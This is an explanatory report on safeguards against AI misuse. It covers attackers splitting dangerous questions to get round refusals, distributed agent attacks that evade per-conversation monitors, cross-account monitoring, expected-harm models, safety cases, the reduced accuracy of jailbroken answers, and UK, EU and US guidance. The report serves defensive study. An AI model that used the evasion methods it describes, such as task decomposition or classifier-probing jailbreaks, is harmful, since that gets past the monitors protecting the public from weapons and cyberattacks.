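Dividing the question helped most against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Against Gemini, which answered most of the questions anyway, a jailbreak worked slightly better than dividing the question. As companies get better at stopping jailbreaks, attackers may therefore have more reason to divide their tasks. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, and answering an exam question is much easier than making a weapon.

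A real case from January 2025 followed a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues cite press reports about a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking how to build a bomb.

### Watching whole sequences of requests

If each request looks innocent, the evidence of misuse is in the pattern across requests. A company can look for patterns within one account, but an attacker may spread the work over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built such an attack to see whether a monitor could catch it (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). An open-weight model had solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises. It solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which knew the overall goal. A monitor that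 read one conversation at a time caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

The team then built a monitor that compares accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group looks suspicious enough, the monitor uses a language model to check whether the related conversations together form an attack. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts.

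The monitor's advantage shrank as the team added more harmless traffic. The main tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a popular service probably has a far larger share of harmless ones. The monitor also cannot track attackers who switch to another company's service or to a model on their own computer.

*Magnet* (2026) proposes that monitors track what users have obtained over many sessions instead of guessing what they intend. This partly avoids the problem of missing context, since a company has a record of its model's answers even if it knows nothing about the user's plans. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might collect much the same answers. Even if the record showed that someone had gathered dangerous knowledge, the company would still need vetting or an investigation to decide whether to worry.

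Timing is another difficulty. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent working through a divided task typically does some damage, such as stealing login details, several requests before it completes the plan. A monitor that waits until the overall goal is clear may correctly identify the attack but be too late to protect the first victims.

### Upstream and downstream safety

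Engineers have long assessed a machine's safety where people use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and trace it to spaceflight and military projects around 1950. They use "upstream" safety for the testing and training that AI developers do on a general model without knowing how people will use it.

Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit how hard it can push. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. A safeguard that matters most in one building may do little in the other, even though the robot is the same.

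A downstream analysis starts with a hazard, such as a medical pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers work backwards to the faults that could cause it, then design the system so that no single fault is enough. They also ask whether the system could hurt someone while working as intended. The phishing email is an example, since the model did what its developer meant it to do.

Engineers sometimes try to analyse a component without knowing how it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. They describe an electric motor that a car maker might put on each wheel, on the rear axle, or in some combination. Anyone who assesses the motor alone has to consider every arrangement. A general AI model has far more possible uses than a motor, which is a practical reason to expect tests of the model alone to give only limited answers.

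Safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while jailbreak attempts often succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but that what is acceptable depends on how the system is used. For example, a 30% success rate hardly matters if the worst outcome is a bank's assistant writing a love poem.

McDermid and colleagues want downstream analysis to build on upstream work, not replace it. Upstream tests of a model can reveal its typical weaknesses, and the engineers who build a product can then check whether those weaknesses would be dangerous there. For example, AI systems often do worse in conditions that differ from their training, so the maker of a self-driving car trained in France would need to ask which German road signs could confuse it. They suggest dividing regulation in a similar way. A shipping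 regulator would handle AI that plans voyages, and a national AI regulator would handle uses that belong to no single industry, such as influencing elections.

Traditional safety engineering is limited here because it developed mainly to deal with faults and accidents, not attackers who look for ways around safeguards. Its methods are also largely manual, which McDermid and colleagues consider unworkable at the scale and speed of general AI.

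### What stronger models change

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about models that received a short request and returned an answer. Newer models often have more context. A coding assistant can read a user's files and the results of its commands, and some assistants remember earlier sessions. This context is probably why the model in the denial-of-service case later resisted an attacker whose story it had first accepted. The claim that models lack context is therefore weaker now than it was in 2024.

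Attackers can respond by revealing less about their purpose. GPT-5 recognised almost every dangerous biology question that Brown and colleagues asked it directly, but it gave away about half of the answers piece by piece. No model, however capable, can infer a purpose from a request that contains no sign of one.

Stronger models also make each successful jailbreak more dangerous. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about creating pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard part for a terrorist was the laboratory work. That work is still an obstacle, but models may now provide more help. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes how trained scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. This is weak evidence of what a novice could do, but Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 also gave cause for concern.

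It is worth refusing more harmless requests when the possible harm is greater. Anthropic originally blocked most biology questions to Fable, which is the same kind of tradeoff that Narayanan and Kapoor accept for nude images. A capable model may therefore need stricter safeguards of its own in some fields, even if it lacks the context to judge each request.

Jones and colleagues expected splitting tasks between models to become more dangerous too as models improve. Their evidence is strongest for improvements to the weaker model. With Claude 3 Opus as the stronger model, the success rate rose from 10% with the smallest Llama 2 to 43% with the largest, although it was only 4% with the middle-sized one. Improving the stronger model made less difference. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with the more capable Opus raised the rate with the largest Llama 2 from 39% to 43%, which is within the margin of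 error. A newer result, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier* in January 2026, does support the prediction. Open-weight models gained more of the harmful ability they had lacked when the material they were given came from stronger guarded models.

### Defences in society

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view further in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation based on a similar outlook. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that their slower adaptation will set the pace of change.

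They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment, or making models behave as intended, is only one. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The spread of strong open-weight models supports that expectation, and a bank or hospital cannot rely on every developer to keep its safeguards in place. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* similarly argues that safeguards on models are neither mandatory nor failsafe.

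Resilience takes different forms for different threats. A company can protect itself against a fraudster's email by scanning attachments, and against a software flaw by repairing it quickly. For biological threats, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening orders for synthetic genetic material, detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them and preparing a response. It also treats the risks of general AI models as part of prevention, which fits O'Keefe's view that the model is one of several places to intervene. Resilience helps much less against sexual images of children, because making and sharing the images is already the harm.

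Interest in this approach is growing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, gives societal resilience its own chapter alongside chapters on building and controlling AI systems. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to AI risks. The framework extends the argument about context to whole countries, since the same model may be more dangerous in a country where hospitals run old software or few laboratories can identify a new disease.

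The burden falls mostly on people who did not build the models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in 2024, noting, for example, that everyone now has to rethink how they judge whether a picture is real. They thought developers should bear some of the burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but saw no legal tool that would make them do so.

Slow adaptation is also a problem for defenders. If organisations take years to change, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, many hospitals and local governments will remain exposed during that time, while a small criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, and the UK's AI Security Institute expects safeguards on the leading models to gain time too.

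## Estimating the risk of a whole deployment

A company can spend money on training its model, on the product around it or on controlling who may use it. Because attack success rates leave out how many people try an attack, a better way to compare these options is expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each kind of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

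Here $N$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success}}$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the expected harm from each success. Safety training and classifiers reduce $P_{\text{success}}$, while bans and vetting reduce $N$. Product design can affect $h$. In Microsoft's scam test, for example, a jailbroken model without speech software could have written a script but not spoken to a victim.

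### A worked example

Suppose that 200 people with harmful intentions each try 50 times to jailbreak a service, and that each try has a 2% chance of success. They make 10,000 tries, so the company should expect 200 successes. This table shows how three safeguards would change that invented figure:

| Safeguard | People | Tries each | Success per try | Expected successes | People who succeed at least once |
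|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 2% | 200 | 127 |
| Better training halves the success rate | 200 | 50 | 1% | 100 | 79 |
| Bans after 10 tries | 200 | 10 | 2% | 40 | 37 |
| Vetting excludes 90% of these people | 20 | 50 | 2% | 20 | 13 |
| All three | 20 | 10 | 1% | 2 | 2 |

The last column uses the formula for repeated tries and matters most when an attacker needs only one answer. By that measure, halving the success rate reduces the number of successful attackers by only 38%, because persistent attackers still have 50 tries.

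Vetting does best only because of the numbers in this example. A classifier that cut the success rate 20-fold, from 2% to 0.1%, would leave 10 successes, half as many as vetting leaves. Anthropic's second set of classifiers achieved about that reduction against computer-generated jailbreaks.

The value of a safeguard also depends on which safeguards the company already has. Better training prevents 100 successes if the company adds it first, but only 2 if bans and vetting have already cut the total to 4. If the training costs $1 million, the company pays $10,000 per success prevented in the first case and $500,000 in the second.

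Vetting and bans also shut out legitimate users. Suppose the service has 100,000 of them, and vetting turns away 5%. Vetting then shuts out 5,000 people and prevents 180 successes, or about 28 people for each success prevented. If the company wrongly bans 0.5% of legitimate users, 500 people lose their accounts and bans prevent 160 successes, or about three people for each. A company might therefore start with bans, even though vetting stops more attackers. It could also vet only the users who want its most dangerous features.

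### What breaks the sum

If everyone in the example evades the bans by opening four more accounts, they still get their 50 tries, so bans alone prevent no successes. With all three safeguards in place, the extra accounts would raise the expected number of successes from 2 to 10.

People may also move to another company's model. Bans alone stop 8,000 of the 10,000 tries. If the banned users make half of those tries on a rival service where 5% succeed, they get 200 successes there, and total successes across both services rise from 200 to 240. The first company would still record an 80% fall in successes. Anterola and colleagues note that AI companies recognise this problem. Google DeepMind, for instance, has said that its safety framework will reduce risk to society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection.

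The calculation also assumes that one person's success does not help anyone else. Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak online that works 80% of the time, however well the company has trained the model. The 10,000 tries made without bans or vetting would then produce 8,000 successes, and the 200 tries made with both would produce 160. The account controls would still help a great deal, but the better training would no longer help at all. A supply of stolen logins would defeat the account controls but not the training.

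An expected total can also mislead when one success could be catastrophic. Going from 200 expected successes to 2 is excellent if each is a minor fraud, but not if any one of them could start an epidemic. With all three safeguards, the company expects 2 successes, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. To get that chance below 1%, it would have to cut the expected number to about 0.01, another 200-fold reduction.

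### How much access controls would have to achieve

Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service. It is lower for a model with restricted access and can be higher for an open-weight model.

They applied this to cyberattacks, using a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year without AI's help. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion a year, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The three safeguards in the invented example would just meet this target, since they reduce successes to 1% of the original number. If attackers opened extra accounts, the figure would rise to 5% and exceed the target.

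The 1.5% is only illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the values themselves, and the estimate of cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also took the $1 billion limit from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

Their evidence is weakest on how well access restrictions work. To check a company's claims, an auditor would need to know how often its identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers get past its monitoring and how often they take over legitimate accounts. Microsoft's experience with stolen keys shows why account takeovers matter.

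### From red-team effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes a more detailed method that measures how much time safeguards add to an attack. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer tries to show that the expected harm from its AI assistant is below a chosen threshold. The assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that it is too weak to help an attacker.

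The case concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that take more than two weeks.

Experts write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected assistant, in any order and with any tools a novice could use. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they got answered after a given amount of effort.

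Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer lets the testers keep their accounts and adds time to their score whenever they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the testers could not try.

The testers also need an incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying bonuses for successful attacks and avoiding testers who own shares in the company, since shareholders would benefit if the product went on sale.

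The second stage converts effort into harm:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $R$ is the expected harm per year, $a$ is the number of attempts and $D$ is the damage from each success. $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the harm that the assistant adds.

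Safeguards reduce $p(t)$ by using up the attacker's time. If somebody does useful work for time $w$ and spends time $E$ getting past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}(w + E) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(w)$$

In another invented example, people make 100 attempts a year. In half of them the attacker gives up after 20 days, and in the other half after 50. For each day of useful work, an attacker spends another day and a half getting past the safeguards, and so gets as much done in 50 days with the protected assistant as in 20 days with the unprotected one.

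| | Chance of success after 20 days | Chance of success after 50 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Unprotected assistant | 4% | 10% | 7 |
| Protected assistant | 1% | 4% | 2.5 |

The protected assistant adds 2 successes a year, compared with 6.5 for the unprotected one. If each success does $10 million of damage, the safeguards prevent $45 million of expected damage a year. The developer can compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards.

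The same calculation can include defences in society. If hospitals repair their software faster, an attack is less likely to succeed, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If they can restore their systems quickly, a successful attack does less damage.

### Updating the estimate after release

A developer cannot rely on its first risk estimate for long, because many more people look for jailbreaks once a product is public. Clymer and colleagues therefore describe a developer that keeps its red team working after release. The team looks for new methods on social media and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. If the developer predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

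Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to carry out their plans. This figure depends on the researchers' example values, so a real developer would need its own estimate.

### The weakest steps

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift calculation:

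- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- People make a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Safeguards do not change which requests attackers make, or in what order.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

They admit that some of these assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them cautious, for example by assuming more requests a day than a novice could use.

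Independence is one of the hardest assumptions to defend. A published jailbreak helps many attackers at once, and may also encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. The simulation covers the first effect but not the second, because it assumes a fixed number of attempts.

The calculation also needs the chance of success without AI, which researchers rarely measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears. They seldom test whether somebody could use that content, or what the same person could have done with a web search. Without that comparison, a developer may attribute to the assistant harm that would have happened anyway.

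Experts have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the system and how much damage they would do. They have little history to guide them when the disaster is rare. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests collecting a range of values from each expert and running many simulations that draw from those ranges. The simulations produce a spread of possible outcomes, which shows the uncertainty without reducing it.

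The method suits slow plans better than fast ones. If a few answers can cause serious harm within days, a response that takes a month is too slow. The denial-of-service operator in the Talos logs, for example, had a working tool before the model began to resist. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Their example also does not cover experts or well-funded groups, such as the one that used Claude for espionage.

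Another weak step in the argument is the requirement that the developer fix dangerous problems within a month, because the only evidence offered that it will is its own policy. The developer's record of responding to reports, such as how quickly OpenAI acted on Mindgard's, would be better evidence. Two companies could have the same red-team results and policy but very different risks if one of them tends to ignore reports.

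Clymer and colleagues call the uplift calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain values. It is probably more useful for finding which estimates matter most than for proving that risk is below a precise threshold. For example, if doubling the time it takes to open a new account changes the result more than doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak, the developer has a reason to work on account checks first.

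### How useful jailbroken answers are

Counting every jailbreak as a success can overstate the harm if, as in Anthropic's classifier tests, the attack also makes the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to test whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they mostly used ordinary maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke them and checked the answers:

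$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model did not refuse. If a model gets 90% right normally and 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak. The worst reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while some caused almost no loss. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss was as high as 26%. How often an attack got past refusals was not consistently related to how good the answers were, so the attack success rate is a poor guide to their usefulness. They also cite research showing that some defences reduce a model's performance, which affects every user.

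Newer results are less reassuring because a stronger model lost less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised requests. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger versions of Llama 3.1, so greater size alone may not reduce the loss.

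The UK AI Security Institute's automated technique from February 2026 caused even less damage, reducing the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. When Zhu and colleagues used it on 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. The attack has to query the classifier repeatedly to learn what gets through, so account monitoring might catch it earlier, but the experiment did not test that.

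Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic and recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse. Their finding is more credible because it counts against their employer's safeguards. However, they tested only Claude models and measured accuracy with harmless multiple-choice questions. Most of the other jailbreaks could not get past the current classifiers. In a preliminary test on a longer agent task, selected jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, so this loss may still matter for complicated work.

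A developer could therefore reduce the estimated number of useful successes by the tax, but only after measuring the tax for the particular model, attack and task. A 92% tax would reduce the 200 successes in the first example to the equivalent of 16, while a 2% tax would leave the equivalent of 196.

### What official guidance requires

GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current safeguards by level. Data filtering and later training are at the model level, and monitoring and access control are at the deployment level. Evaluations before release are at the governance level because they inform the decision about whether and how to release a model. Official guidance in the UK, the EU and the US covers these levels unevenly.

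The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* come closest to judging the deployment as a whole. They recommend that a developer first set its requirements and list its safeguards, including those on access. The developer then collects evidence, such as red-team results, and has outsiders gather or review it. Finally, it plans regular reassessments and explains in writing why the evidence is sufficient. The principles leave the choice of safeguards to the developer and do not cover protection against theft of the model.

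The EU's approach has more legal weight. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code gives companies a way to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, says providers must decide before deployment what level of risk is acceptable, reduce risks proportionately, monitor them and respond to incidents. The chapter also covers theft of the model and threats from insiders, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

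That chapter applies to companies that provide models, not to AI systems that others build with them, although providers must consider the context of use. This could leave a gap when an operator weakens a model's refusals by giving it tools or a different system prompt. The EU's separate ban on nudification does apply to AI systems.

In the US, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft voluntary guidance that directly addresses misuse. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), welcomed the draft's expanded advice for other companies in the AI supply chain, which could help with the gap between developers and operators.

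More recent federal policy has focused on testing models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that an order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess leading models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to block a release. Ten days after the order, however, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5, so companies could not assume they faced only voluntary measures. The White House finished a framework for the tests in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

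In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. This definition excludes a user's jailbreak, but many of the practices would still help after one, such as checking that monitoring works, preserving evidence and telling the people affected.

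| Guidance | Model | Product and access | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles | Evidence that safeguards resist attack | A plan for safeguards on the system and on access | Outside review, regular reassessment and a written justification |
| EU code | Evaluation and protection against theft | Monitoring and proportionate safeguards, but only by model providers | Limits on acceptable risk, incident response and protection against insiders |
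| US guidance | Up to 30 days of government testing | Draft advice for companies in the supply chain | Practices for incidents with agents that act without instructions |

The UK and EU documents deal more directly than the US tests with what happens after release.

US state law can penalise developers without necessarily holding them to a common standard. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. A company that promises strict identity checks and fails to carry them out could therefore face a penalty that a company with a weaker promise avoids.
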